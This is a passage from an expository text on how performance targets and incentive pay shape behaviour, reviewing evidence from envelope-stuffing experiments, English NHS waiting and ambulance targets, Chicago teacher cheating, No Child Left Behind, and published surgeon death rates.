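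Al-Ubaydli and colleagues explain the result by what workers inferred about the employer from the pay scheme. An employer who counts each person's envelopes can probably check their quality too, so the workers took more care.

To test this explanation, the researchers had students in San Diego play managers and workers in a laboratory game. Workers chose a low or high level (1 or 2) for both quantity and quality. A quarter of the managers could detect poor quality, and detection triggered an automatic fine, but workers did not know which managers these were. When a computer picked the pay scheme at random, workers could learn nothing about the manager from it, and the trade-off appeared. In the sessions where players kept the same role throughout, average quality was 1.5 under fixed pay and 1.2 under piece rates. When managers chose the scheme themselves, those who could detect poor quality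 usually chose piece rates and the others almost never did. Quality was then 1.3 under fixed pay and 1.8 under piece rates.

The Chicago workers may also have been returning the favour of higher pay. In a further experiment, the researchers surprised 27 workers with $18 an hour instead of $9. These workers packed about as many envelopes as a comparison group on ordinary pay. They made fewer errors with the address list, but the difference was not significant once the researchers adjusted for workers' characteristics and the day. Returning a favour is therefore unlikely to explain the piece-rate results on its own.

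The envelope experiment is good evidence that a reward for quantity need not damage quality. It is weaker evidence against the model of Holmstrom and Milgrom, because the piece rate did not produce the rise in quantity expected under both that model and the signalling theory. Critical errors also varied so much between workers on fixed pay that a few careless people may account for most of the difference, which makes that figure much less reliable than the result for the address list.

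The signal probably also fades. The Chicago workers were hired for two days and had to guess what their employer could check. They were careful about unmeasured work because they thought someone might measure it, and they also wanted the agency to find them more jobs. Teachers or police officers who have lived with an indicator for ten years know what it leaves out, so their position is closer to the game in which the computer chose.

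### What the models take for granted

These models assume that the employer knows what the work is for, wants to achieve it, and makes the best use of the available measures. Such an employer would never offer the librarian 2 an hour for lending. The theory can therefore explain why a badly chosen reward does harm, but not why a ministry would choose it or keep it for twenty years. One explanation, from Power, is that organisations choose measures that an outsider can check. A minister who answers to voters may also gain more from a rising indicator than from better work that they cannot see. The pay schemes in the models are also simple, whereas real targets often reward people only for crossing a threshold, or become harder after a good year.

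Economists noticed some of these gaps early. Gibbons (1998), in *Incentives in Organizations*, called for agency theory to draw on organisational sociology and social psychology. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) criticises research on accounting and control for reducing Kerr's broad idea of a reward system to incentive pay, and for treating measurement and reward as enough to produce the behaviour an organisation wants.

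Much of the displacement in universities and law schools did not involve a bonus. The models can explain some of it by treating the fear of dismissal or of a fall in the ranking as a kind of pay. They are less able to explain Ridgway's observation that people can take a measure meant only to inform as a definition of their job, an effect that researchers have since studied in the laboratory. The librarian who earns 2 an hour for lending still knows that helping readers matters. If the council stopped paying her for loans, she would return the next morning to four hours of lending and four of helping readers, whereas a librarian who had come to believe that loans were the purpose of the library would not.

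## Natural experiments with targets in British health care

Researchers testing the multitask model in a real public service need similar organisations that face different penalties for missing a target. Such cases are rare because governments tend to introduce a policy everywhere at once. Britain created one almost by accident in 1999, when the UK government handed the National Health Service (NHS) in Scotland and Wales to new administrations. Only England went on to punish hospitals publicly for long waits.

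### Stars and sackings

In the early 1990s some NHS patients waited more than two years for a non-urgent operation. In 2000 the English government announced that the longest permitted wait for admission would fall in yearly steps from 18 months to six by the end of 2005. From 2001 to 2005 it also published a rating of zero to three stars for each hospital trust, the NHS body that runs one or more hospitals. Ambulance trusts joined the scheme in 2002. Each rating was based on about 50 targets and indicators, but a few "key targets" mattered most. Six of the nine key targets for hospitals concerned waiting.

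Trusts with three stars won more freedom from central control. The health secretary called the first 12 trusts with no stars the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) describes a hospital with no stars where nurses asked for changing rooms because people accosted them in the street when they wore their uniforms. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood called the regime "targets and terror".

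Wales and Scotland also had waiting targets, but they did not rank their hospitals, and people in both services believed that missing them brought extra money. Health spending rose quickly in all three countries, so the difference in penalties is the obvious explanation for any difference in results, but England also made its targets harder every year and paid closer attention to each hospital. The comparison therefore measures only the combined effect of these policies, the published rankings and the threats to managers' jobs.

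### Eight minutes

Ambulance services in all the UK countries adopted the same target of reaching 75 per cent of calls about possibly life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. England and Wales both aimed to meet it in 2001, but only England made it a key target in a public rating.

The English average passed 75 per cent in 2003. Wales missed the target, so its government lowered it to 65 per cent in 2004 and 60 per cent in 2005, and the service missed those too. Scotland was also below 60 per cent in the mid-2000s, and Northern Ireland reached 51 per cent in 2005–06. Those two countries had set later deadlines, so Wales is the fairer comparison. Welsh auditors found that the Welsh service spent more per head than rural English services and performed worse. They also checked whether Wales classified calls differently, and found that English rules would have added only 0.6 per cent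 to its count of life-threatening calls.

The English services also had to meet several other standards, which carried different weights in the star ratings. The table uses the figures that Bevan and Hamblin collected.

| Standard | Weight in the star ratings | Trusts meeting it, 2000–01 (of 32) | Trusts meeting it, 2004–05 (of 31) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of life-threatening calls within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 | 26 |
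| 95% of life-threatening calls within 14 minutes (urban) or 19 (rural) | Key target | 19 | 25 |
| 95% of other emergency calls within 14 or 19 minutes | Minor target for most of the period | 13 | 7 |
| 75% of other emergency calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 |

Ambulance trusts improved where the ratings put most weight, which is strong evidence that the ratings changed what trusts did. A general improvement, from better vehicles or more money, should have raised the figures in all four rows.

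The fall from 13 trusts to seven looks like the displacement that the multitask model predicts, and it may also have been good medicine. Ambulance services had begun sorting calls by urgency so that crews would reach a patient with a heart attack before one with a broken wrist, which naturally slows responses to less urgent calls. Response times do not show what happened to either group of patients, so they are not enough to judge whether the change was worthwhile.

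### Waiting for an operation

At the end of March 2003, English hospitals reported almost nobody waiting more than 12 months for admission. In Scotland 10 per cent of waiting patients had waited that long, compared with 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland (Bevan and Hood, 2006, *What's Measured Is What Matters*).

A simple comparison like this does not account for where each country started or what would have happened without the policy. Economists therefore compare the changes in each country, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the share of patients waiting over six months falls from 30 to 26 per cent in England while it rises from 20 to 23 per cent in Scotland. The share has fallen by 4 percentage points in England and risen by 3 in Scotland, so the estimated effect of the English policy is a fall of 7 points. This estimate is right only if the share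 would have changed by the same amount in both countries without the policy.

Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, compared waiting times in England and Scotland from 1997 to 2004, leaving out the year of devolution. The two countries' trends did not differ significantly before the policy. Afterwards, the share of patients waiting over six months fell by 6 to 9 percentage points in England relative to Scotland, depending on the data. On the lower estimates, this relative fall was about 20 per cent of the 1997 level, compared with 35 per cent for waits over nine months and 60 per cent for waits over a year.

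The range exists because Scotland's published figures were misleading. Scotland left out patients who had postponed treatment, who needed highly specialised care, or whom it judged a low clinical priority. In December 2002 almost 109,000 people were waiting in Scotland, but the published figures included only about 79,000 of them. On those figures hardly anyone waited more than a year. If Scotland had counted as England did, it would have missed its own target, so a government can evidently make its figures look better than they should even when no manager's job depends on them.

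A second paper, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), covers the whole range of waits. Relative to Scotland, the average English wait fell by 13 days. The wait that only one patient in ten exceeded fell by 55 days, while the shortest waits grew by about a day.

The estimates imply that the average wait fell by only about four days in England and rose by about eight in Scotland. Much of the 13-day gain therefore depends on the assumption that English waits would otherwise have lengthened as Scottish ones did. This is plausible, because waits also lengthened in Wales and Northern Ireland. Patients who would otherwise have waited longest gained the most.

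English hospitals do not appear to have shortened waits by neglecting other work. Propper and colleagues found that planned admissions rose by 11 per cent relative to Scotland, while emergency admissions and length of stay did not change significantly. The share of patients who died within 30 days of admission fell by a third of a percentage point relative to Scotland, and the share who died after emergency admission for a heart attack fell by 2.1 points.

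The evidence does not show that the targets saved those lives. The researchers also compared English hospitals with one another, measuring the pressure on each by the share of its patients who would breach the target unless treated that quarter. Hospitals under more pressure admitted more patients, but their death rates were no different. The safest conclusion is that the targets did no detectable harm to the survival of treated patients.

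*Naming and shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) compared England with Wales and found that the targets removed almost all the longest waits from a typical English trust. It also found that after the 18-month and 15-month limits took effect, more patients waited between three and nine months. Hospitals seem to have met the early targets partly by treating patients near the limit first and leaving others to wait longer. Without this reshuffling, the average wait in the first two years would have been up to a month shorter. The effect had gone by the fourth year.

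This partly conflicts with the Scottish comparison, in which Propper and colleagues found no sign that hospitals had reordered treatment at the expense of urgent cases. But the two results may be compatible, because a hospital could have kept admitting urgent patients within a fortnight while making someone with a moderately painful hip wait seven months instead of four.

### What ministers could not see

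All these studies rely on records that hospitals or ambulance services produced themselves. Bevan and Hood asked under what conditions a government can safely manage a service through such records, and compared the English regime with Soviet planning.

In their account, a government that manages by targets lets a part stand for the whole (synecdoche). Some of what a hospital does has good measures, which they call "dials" because a manager can read performance straight from them. More of it has only poor measures, or "tin openers", which show where someone needs to investigate. A high death rate, for example, may reflect bad surgery or very sick patients. Both terms come from an earlier book by Carter, Klein and Day. A third area of work leaves no usable data. Managing by targets is safe only if the dials, perhaps with help from the tin openers, cover enough of what matters.

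Three kinds of gaming were common in the Soviet Union. The ratchet effect occurs when planners base next year's target on this year's output, so managers have a reason to hold back to avoid a harder target. A threshold effect occurs when everyone faces the same target, which gives those below it a reason to improve but those above it a reason to slip back towards it. Output distortion means reaching the target at the expense of work that it leaves out, as when a Soviet factory filled its quota with shoddy goods.

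Remedies for ratchet and threshold effects conflict. Planners can leave good performers less room to slacken by basing each target on past performance, but that strengthens the ratchet effect. England's waiting targets were the same for every hospital, and ministers announced them years ahead, so a good year did not bring a harder target. Propper and colleagues found no cluster of waits just below the limit, although a common target might be expected to produce one. Because the limit dropped every year, a patient left waiting just under this year's maximum would soon be over next year's. The ambulance target stayed at 75 per cent, and trusts did seem to aim just high enough to meet it.

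How much gaming occurs also depends on the people involved. Bevan and Hood describe four types:

- "Saints" report their own failures. St George's in London twice drew attention to bad results in its heart and lung transplant programme, and suspended the programme itself.
- "Honest triers" do not volunteer bad news but do not hide it. Bristol Royal Infirmary did not conceal the very high death rate among children who had heart surgery there in the 1990s.
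- "Reactive gamers" share the government's aims but will play the system when they have a reason and a chance. When family doctors had to see patients within 48 hours, many practices stopped booking appointments further ahead than that.
- "Rational maniacs" reject the aims altogether and manipulate data to hide what they do. The example is Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients and seemed able to stop when he thought he was under suspicion.

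Targets can change the mix of honest and dishonest managers. If an honest manager reports 73 per cent, misses the target and loses her job, while a neighbour who manipulates the figures keeps his, other managers have a reason to manipulate theirs. Bevan and Hood compare this to Gresham's law, by which bad money drives out good.

A minister who learns that an ambulance trust reached 76 per cent of urgent calls in time therefore can't tell which of four things produced that figure. The service may have improved in every way the minister would want. It may have become faster in town by moving ambulances away from villages, so that a neglected part of the job got worse. It may have met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, for instance by sending crews to mild cases that count as urgent before serious cases that don't. Or it may have missed the target and altered the records.

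### Spikes, corridors and lost records

Investigators from the Commission for Health Improvement (CHI), which then regulated the quality of English health care, found a way to detect altered ambulance response times. If crews drive as fast as they can, a chart of response times declines unevenly after its peak, with no sudden change at eight minutes. In some trusts, the chart had a spike at eight minutes and a hole immediately after it. The investigators used the number of responses between seven and eight minutes to predict the number between eight and nine, then compared this prediction with the recorded number. They concluded that staff in about a third of trusts had "corrected" times to meet the eight-minute target.

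The method can also show that a trust was not manipulating its times. One trust's recorded times spiked at every minute because staff rounded them to the nearest minute by hand.

Bevan and Hamblin report CHI's estimate that even the most dramatic corrections would have improved a trust's performance by at most 6 per cent, while performance had risen by up to 20 per cent since 1999. If both figures are percentage points, a trust that rose from 55 to 75 per cent with the largest corrections would really have reached 69 per cent. It would still have gained 14 points but missed the target. Bevan and Hamblin had both worked for bodies that helped to run the star ratings, but they severely criticise the failure to stop such practices.

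The 6 per cent covers only altered times. Trusts also differed in when they started the clock and in what they counted as life-threatening, which ranged from under 10 per cent of emergency calls to over 50 per cent. Staff at many trusts alleged that colleagues reclassified calls according to whether an ambulance could arrive in time, though CHI found hard evidence of this only once. A trust that had always used a loose definition would look better than its neighbours every year, but its figures would not improve over time for that reason alone. The differing definitions therefore distort comparisons between trusts more than measurements of progress, unless trusts changed their definitions.

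The practice continued after it was exposed. CHI had identified Wiltshire's ambulance service as one of the worst offenders. Auditors later found that its control room staff had changed the times of nearly 600 calls about life-threatening emergencies between April 2005 and July 2006. In 2006 a national audit found that six of 31 trusts had failed to record response times accurately.

Hospitals altered waiting lists as well. The National Audit Office reported in 2001 that nine trusts had adjusted their lists improperly, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. In 2002 the Audit Commission made spot checks at 41 trusts and found errors in at least one indicator at 19, but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three. Many of the errors were apparently accidental. Bevan and Hood conclude from such studies that between 7 and 33 per cent of organisations gamed the targets, depending on the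 study, and warn that nobody had checked for gaming systematically.

Besides its main regulator and two national audit offices, English health care had nearly 20 other bodies that inspected or assessed it, but none of them routinely audited the data behind the star ratings. Bevan and Hood call this gap the "audit hole". Ministers who wanted good news had little reason to have the data audited. This fits well with Michael Power's argument that audits produce comfort more than criticism, but it is awkward for the audit society thesis because the problem was too little checking of the data behind the ratings.

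A large hospital caused the worst documented harm without falsifying any records. It met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost vision over two years as a result, while the indicator showed only an improvement.

### Four hours in the emergency department

Another key target required emergency departments to admit, transfer or discharge patients within four hours. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients stayed longer. Between April and June 2004 only 5.3 per cent did, although more people were using the departments.

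Hospitals achieved some of this through tricks. Some brought in extra staff or cancelled operations while officials took the measurements. Others left patients in ambulances outside until the department was sure it could deal with them in time, so those ambulances could not respond to other emergencies. A related target required a bed within 12 hours for patients doctors had decided to admit, and some hospitals responded by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

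Hospitals could not easily manipulate surveys of patients, so these provide a check on the official figures. The share of patients who said they had spent less than four hours in the department rose from 69 per cent in 2002/03 to 77 per cent in 2004/05. The official figure rose from about 77 per cent in 2002 to 96 per cent in 2004/05. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but their memories are probably about as unreliable in one year as in another, so the change in their answers is more informative than the level. It suggests a real improvement of around 8 percentage points, compared with 19 in the official figures. The comparison is rough because the periods do not match exactly.

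Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They used data from all 155 English hospital trusts between 2003 and 2006 to look for gaming and "effort substitution", their term for neglecting unmeasured work. They found large improvements in waiting times and no evidence of any of the harmful side effects critics had predicted.

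According to *Lessons from the 4-hour standard in England for Australia*, an inquiry into the Mid Staffordshire trust reached nearly the opposite conclusion, finding that an excessive focus on time-based targets had caused a significant increase in deaths and a major outbreak of infection.

Both findings could be true, since an average over 155 trusts can show no harm even if care at one of them is disastrous. The study of every trust is much better evidence on whether targets usually damage care than an inquiry into a hospital where things had gone wrong. An inquiry at a single hospital also cannot easily separate the effect of the targets from that of poor leadership. But the average does not lessen the harm to patients in Stafford, and a government that threatens every manager in the country should expect a few to respond very badly.

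The trolleys and queuing ambulances are harder to reconcile with a finding of no dysfunction. Much of the evidence for these practices comes from before 2004, so they may have faded as departments reorganised, just as the reshuffling of waiting lists did. Statistical tests can also miss harm that the data do not record. Edwards and Black (2023) point out that hospitals sometimes move patients to another unit just before the four hours expire, and these patients could then wait longer for treatment.

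### Shame without sackings

English managers feared for both their reputations and their jobs. An experiment in Wisconsin helps to separate the effects of these two fears. As Bevan and Hamblin describe it, Judith Hibbard and colleagues studied a report that rated 24 hospitals on deaths and complications. For one group of hospitals, the results appeared on a website, in the local newspaper and in libraries. In a second group, only the managers received the results, and a third group received no report.

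Hospitals with a public report made significantly greater efforts to improve quality than hospitals with only a private one, especially where the public report showed them doing badly. This means that information alone was not enough to produce the same effort.

The Wisconsin managers said they were worried about their hospital's reputation, and that worry was apparently enough to motivate them. Their motive was not commercial, since they did not expect to lose patients, and patients did not in fact move from low-rated hospitals to high-rated ones. Law schools had more to lose, because applicants and employers did act on their rankings.

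Hibbard proposed that a public report changes behaviour only if it ranks organisations, reaches a wide audience, is easy to understand and will be followed by another. The star ratings met all four conditions, and the Welsh and Scottish systems did not. The experiment strengthens the case that publicity contributed to England's results. But it measured efforts to improve, and a hospital worried about its reputation can also put effort into just looking better.

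Bevan and Hamblin conclude that if a measure gives nobody a reason to cheat, probably nobody takes it seriously, so a government that wants results has to plan for gaming from the start. Bevan and Hood suggest auditing the data independently and sending inspectors to hospitals. They would also leave some uncertainty about exactly what assessors will measure and when, just as drivers may know where a speed camera is but not whether it is switched on.

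### How much of the improvement was real

For planned operations, the best evidence comes from hospital discharge records. Ministers did not use these to judge hospitals, so managers had less reason to distort them. One of the main ways to manipulate the official figures was to "suspend" a patient who was supposedly unfit or unavailable for surgery, which stopped the official clock. Discharge records cover the whole time from the decision to admit until the admission itself, including any suspension. In these records, Propper and colleagues still found that the share of waits over six months fell by about 6 percentage points, almost the same as in the published figures, so most of the measured gain was not due to suspensions.

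Hospitals nevertheless did some gaming. When the share of patients about to breach a target rose by one percentage point, hospitals suspended about 2 per cent more patients and removed nearly 3 per cent more from the list. Propper and colleagues suggest that this was either better management of the lists or too small a problem to affect outcomes. Some of it surely was good management, since lists contain people who have died, recovered or gone elsewhere. But their quality measures cover only patients whom hospitals treated, so they omit anyone who was struck off a list and never operated on. In England, about 15 per cent of those who left the list each quarter had been removed rather than admitted.

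The targets also left out the time before a patient joined the list, because the clock started when a specialist decided to admit the patient, not when a family doctor made the referral. Healthcare Economist's *Will a VA scandal happen in England* (2014) quotes a study by Marques and colleagues of English hospital records from 2006 to 2009, which found that official waits fell drastically but the total time patients waited in hospital care did not. Patients with shorter official waits had spent longer in a "work-up" period before they joined the list. The study covers years after the star ratings had ended, so it does not disprove the earlier gains, but some of those waits may also have moved to an earlier stage.

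The government justified the eight-minute ambulance target by estimating that it could save up to 1,800 heart attack patients under 75 each year. Researchers in Scotland had found that 6 per cent of people whose hearts stopped outside hospital survived to go home when an ambulance came within 14 minutes. They estimated that responses within eight or five minutes would raise this to between 8 and 10 per cent. But their data came from years when nobody's job depended on meeting the eight-minute target. The star ratings did not record whether crews restarted more hearts, so nobody can say how many of the 1,800 lives the faster responses saved.

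The value of shorter waits is easier to estimate, and it is modest. Propper and colleagues calculated that the policy saved patients about 580,000 months a year of waiting beyond the six-month mark, and valued this at £58 million, or roughly 0.1 per cent of the NHS budget. They regard this figure as a lower bound because it omits any benefit to patients who waited less than six months.

LSE's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*, a 2014 summary of Bevan's research, reports that Scotland transformed its performance to match England's after it strengthened accountability for its own targets. This is close to a second test, because the comparison country got a similar result after adopting a similar policy. It makes it less likely that the original difference was due to something peculiar to England.

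The same summary recommends sanctions where a target measures something important and is hard to manipulate, and gives ambulance response times as an example. This is a strange choice, because a third of trusts altered their response times. Response times are still worth targeting, because speed matters to a person whose heart has stopped.

### Eighteen weeks, and the return of league tables

England kept tightening the limit after the star ratings ended. According to OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, the maximum wait fell to 18 weeks in 2008. The change in the starting point mattered at least as much as the shorter limit. The new standard ran from the family doctor's referral to the start of treatment, so a hospital could no longer improve its figure by keeping patients in work-up. It could still remove people from the list, which Edwards and Black described in 2023 as a form of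 gaming.

In September 2025 the government again began to rank English trusts publicly, in league tables that it updates every quarter. The tables meet Hibbard's four conditions, so trusts near the bottom will probably respond, but patients may not benefit. Experience with the star ratings suggests checking total waits from referral, what happens to people whom hospitals remove from their lists, and whether patients lose follow-up appointments, as the eye patients did.

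## Statistical studies of schools and surgeons, and reviews that pool many cases

The best-known popular version of the complaint against indicators is *The Tyranny of Metrics*, by the historian Jerry Muller. Muller (2018) argues that organisations with a great deal of data come to undervalue people's judgement, and calls the cause "metric fixation". The opening chapter, *The Argument in a Nutshell*, describes this as the belief that standardised numbers can and should replace judgement based on experience, that publishing the numbers makes institutions carry out their purposes, and that the best way to motivate staff is to reward or punish them according to the numbers.

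### A catalogue of failures

Some harms on Muller's list are losses of information. Managers measure whatever is easiest, or record what they spent instead of what they achieved, and standardised figures leave out the context that people need to interpret them. Other harms are forms of gaming. A service may turn away difficult clients, which Muller calls "creaming", or lower its standards, as airlines do when they lengthen scheduled flight times to look more punctual. Muller adds that rewards tied to numbers lower morale and discourage innovation. When managers notice these problems, they typically add more measures, which take up more time.

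One of the oldest examples is "payment by results", which the British politician Robert Lowe introduced in Victorian schools in 1862. An inspector questioned every pupil once a year, and the school lost a small part of its grant for each pupil who was absent or failed. The critic Matthew Arnold, who worked as a school inspector, complained that pupils crammed facts and could not reason. He also predicted that the scheme would take money from schools for the poor, whose pupils were the most likely to miss the test or fail it.

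Muller defines metric fixation as holding on to these beliefs despite their bad consequences. A hospital where targets work well doesn't have metric fixation by this definition, so we can't use the concept to work out how many such hospitals there are. Muller includes some successes and calls the book's case studies "suggestive rather than definitive". But he also writes that "anything that can be measured and rewarded will be gamed", which no collection of failures can establish. Power's critics made the same complaint about his choice of cases.

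*A Good Servant But a Poor Master* (Asselineau, Grolleau and Mzoughi, 2022) cites research by Olsen on how citizens evaluate public organisations. People said they preferred statistics, but individual stories influenced their judgement more.

Studies that cover every classroom or patient avoid this problem.

### Altered answers in Chicago

In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for teachers and administrators who had cheated on a multiple-choice test that Chicago's public schools give every spring. They had each pupil's answer to each question from 1993 to 2000, for more than 40,000 classes.

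A teacher who alters answer sheets is likely to leave two kinds of evidence. The class's scores jump that year and then stagnate or fall the next, because the pupils have not learned the material. The answers may also show odd patterns, such as half the class giving the same run of correct answers to the hardest questions after getting easy ones wrong.

An honest class can have suspicious answers or scores that jump and then fall back, and in most classes the two are almost unrelated. But among classes with the most suspicious answers, the share whose scores jumped and then fell back was much higher than the trend in the other classes would predict. Jacob and Levitt treated this excess as cheating. Suppose 1,000 classes have very suspicious answers and the trend predicts that 60 will show the jump and fall. If 160 do, about 100 probably cheated, although the calculation does not identify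 which ones.

Jacob and Levitt used this method to estimate that serious cheating took place in 4 to 5 per cent of classrooms each year. The method found no cheating when they shuffled real pupils into imaginary classes, so it does not flag classes automatically. But it misses many real cases. When they altered six answers for half the pupils in a class, it detected the change less than 60 per cent of the time.

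Their best evidence comes from a retest. In spring 2002 the school system let them choose more than 100 classrooms to take another version of the test a few weeks after the original, under conditions that made cheating impossible. The table shows average reading gains since spring 2001, in the test's own units. The average Chicago classroom gained 14.3 units on the original test.

| Classrooms | Gain on the original test | Gain on the retest |
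|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Ordinary gains and suspicious answers | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gains and normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

On the original scores, the classes in the first and third rows both seemed to have excellent teachers. On the retest, the excess gains disappeared in the first row but remained in the third. The second row is perhaps more worrying, because anyone using the original scores to find struggling classrooms would have missed these classes. They looked slightly better than average, but their pupils had learned only about half as much as usual in a year.

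Jacob and Levitt also tested whether cheating grew with the stakes, as Muller says it tends to. From 1996 Chicago put a school on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of its pupils reached the national norm in reading. It also began to hold back pupils in certain grades who scored below a minimum. Each policy raised the rate of cheating on a given test by roughly half a percentage point, from a base of 1.1 per cent, in classrooms that had scored well below average, but made no significant difference in those that had scored well above it. The city could close a school on probation and dismiss its staff, but it did not do this to any elementary school in those years, so the threat alone seems to have been enough to increase cheating.

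Cheating accounted for no more than 10 per cent of the rise in Chicago's scores between 1993 and 1999, according to an early estimate by the two researchers reported in The Chicago Reporter. But the rest of the rise may not all have reflected learning. Jacob and Levitt cite studies of schools in several places that raised their results without altering answer sheets. Some neglected subjects that were not tested or moved pupils into special education. Others served higher-calorie meals on test days or suspended disruptive pupils during the tests.

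### Pupils near the pass mark

The No Child Left Behind Act, which Congress passed in 2001, required every American state to test its pupils each year and to act against schools that did not improve enough. States judged schools largely by the share of pupils who scored "proficient". *Has NCLB Encouraged Educational Triage* (Ballou and Springer, 2017) describes a common criticism of the law, which is that it gives schools a reason to neglect pupils who will pass anyway and pupils who are too far behind to pass that year.

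Suppose the pass mark is 60, and ten hours of tutoring would raise any pupil's score by five points. A school gains a pass by tutoring a pupil who would otherwise get 57, but not by tutoring one who would get 30 or 85, even though all three would learn equally well.

Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach tested this in *Left Behind by Design* (2010). They compared Chicago fifth-graders who took the Illinois state test in 2002, when the new law had given it consequences, with those who took it in 2001. They used third-grade scores to identify similar pupils in the two groups. Pupils in the middle of the range did better in reading and maths than similar pupils had the year before. The weakest pupils did not, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed. The city's 1996 reform had produced a similar pattern.

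The evidence for displacement here is that the gains were uneven, since a general improvement in teaching should have helped the weakest pupils too. The gains among pupils in the middle may well have been real. If so, the harm was that some children received attention at the expense of others, and average scores would have shown only an improvement. Another possible explanation for the uneven gains is that the weakest pupils needed a different kind of help and would have gained little from extra teaching anyway.

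Evidence from North Carolina does not fit the pattern. In *Status vs. Growth*, Helen Ladd and Douglas Lauen followed individual pupils in the state over ten years. Pupils below the pass mark made gains, more clearly in maths than in reading, and there was little or no sign that schools ignored those far below it. Instead, higher achievers lost out, doing worse in reading when the state judged schools by the share of pupils who passed, but not when it judged them by how much each pupil had progressed.

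A pass mark does not always lead schools to abandon their weakest pupils. Chicago may have been unusual because only 29 per cent of its pupils reached the national norm in reading. A school can try to help all its failing pupils if there are only a handful, but it has to choose among them when most pupils are failing.

### Tests that carried no reward

The National Assessment of Educational Progress can help to show whether rising test scores in the United States reflect real learning, because it gives a sample of pupils in each state the same questions and no school gains or loses by the results. Dee and Jacob (2009), in *The Achievement Consequences of the No Child Left Behind Act*, used it to estimate the effect of the law. Some states already held schools to account for test scores, so the law changed less for them. Dee and Jacob compared score trends in these states with trends in states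 where such accountability was new.

By 2007 the law had raised fourth-graders' maths scores by about 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. Eighth-graders also improved in maths, especially those who had been doing badly. Reading scores did not improve in either grade.

This is good evidence against the view that accountability only inflates scores. Teachers had no reason to cheat on the national test, and drilling pupils in the format of their state's test would have helped much less on the national one. It also shows that a target can improve something close to its purpose, although the national maths and reading tests do not cover history, science or curiosity.

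The same check produced less encouraging results in Chicago. Brian Jacob, who also worked on the study of cheating, examined the city's 1996 reform in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005). Maths and reading scores rose sharply on the test the city used to judge schools, but younger pupils did no better than before on a separate state test that had few consequences. Jacob also found that teachers shifted time away from science and social studies.

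The two results are compatible, because the policies, tests and years were different. They suggest that nobody can assume in advance what share of a gain is real. Even in the national study, pupils gained in only one of the two subjects that the law covered.

### Surgeons and their patients

In December 1990 New York State began to publish each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, which reroutes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. It added figures for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published figures for both hospitals and surgeons in November of that year. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were.

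The adjustment can account only for what the state's records contain, and a surgeon who examines a patient knows more. The records may list two patients as diabetic when one has a much more severe case. A surgeon can improve a published rating by declining the patient who is sicker than the records suggest.

Suppose a hospital operates on 800 patients with a 1 per cent risk of dying and 200 with a 10 per cent risk, and its records don't show which patients are which. On average 28 patients die, a rate of 2.8 per cent. If the hospital then turns the 200 sicker patients away, 8 of the remaining 800 die, and its rate falls to 1 per cent. But if 15 per cent of those it turned away die without surgery, that adds 30 deaths, so the total rises from 28 to 38 even though the published rate has fallen by almost two-thirds.

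New York's published death rates did fall. Bevan and Hamblin quote Mark Chassin, a former state health commissioner, who wrote that by 1992 New York had the lowest risk-adjusted death rate of any state. Chassin described how four hospitals had set about improving. As in the Wisconsin experiment, hospitals acted to protect their reputations rather than to keep patients. Most hospitals that the state had not named as poor performers made little use of the data.

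In *Is More Information Better*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) accepted that deaths among bypass patients had fallen but disputed the reason. Using insurance records for elderly Americans from 1987 to 1994, they found that the share of bypass patients who died within a year fell by about one percentage point in New York and Pennsylvania relative to other states, a drop close to what earlier studies had reported.

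They then looked at everyone who had been admitted with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. Surgeons could not change who was in this group by turning patients away, and an ambulance usually takes a heart attack patient to a nearby hospital. If publishing death rates had improved heart care, these patients should have benefited. If surgeons had only become choosier, bypass patients would look healthier, but heart attack patients as a whole would do no better.

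Dranove and colleagues judged how ill patients were by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year. On this measure, bypass patients in the two states became 4 to 5 per cent less ill relative to those elsewhere, while heart attack patients did not. Heart attack patients as a group had more bypass operations than before, but the increase was entirely among those who had not been in hospital the previous year.

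Outcomes for heart attack patients got worse on average. The share who returned to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about half a percentage point. Among patients who had been in hospital the year before, it rose by about two points, from a base of 9.4 per cent. Deaths in this sicker group rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis, but the increase was not significant in the other. Hospital spending rose too, and Dranove and colleagues concluded that the published rates had left patients worse off, at least in the short run.

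Doctors' own accounts support the idea that surgeons became choosier. In a 1996 survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63 per cent of heart surgeons said they had begun to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery because of the published rates. Among cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, 59 per cent said it had become harder to find a surgeon for the severely ill.

The reason the sicker heart attack patients did so much worse is less clear. In the main analysis, their chance of a bypass hardly changed, and angioplasties, in which a doctor widens an artery with a small balloon, fell by only about 1.5 per 100 patients. These changes can hardly explain why two more in every 100 returned with heart failure. Dranove and colleagues suggest that hospitals became more cautious in ways the data do not record, and they also found that treatment started later.

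Heart attack patients made up only about a quarter of elderly bypass patients, so the others may have fared differently. Only two states published death rates, so something else that happened there in the early 1990s could also have affected the results. Dranove and colleagues checked for this by comparing the two states with just three of their neighbours. The extra heart failure among sicker patients remained, but the rise in spending was no longer significant.

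Publication also had a benefit, because teaching hospitals, which are often better equipped for difficult cases, began to treat a larger share of the most severely ill patients.

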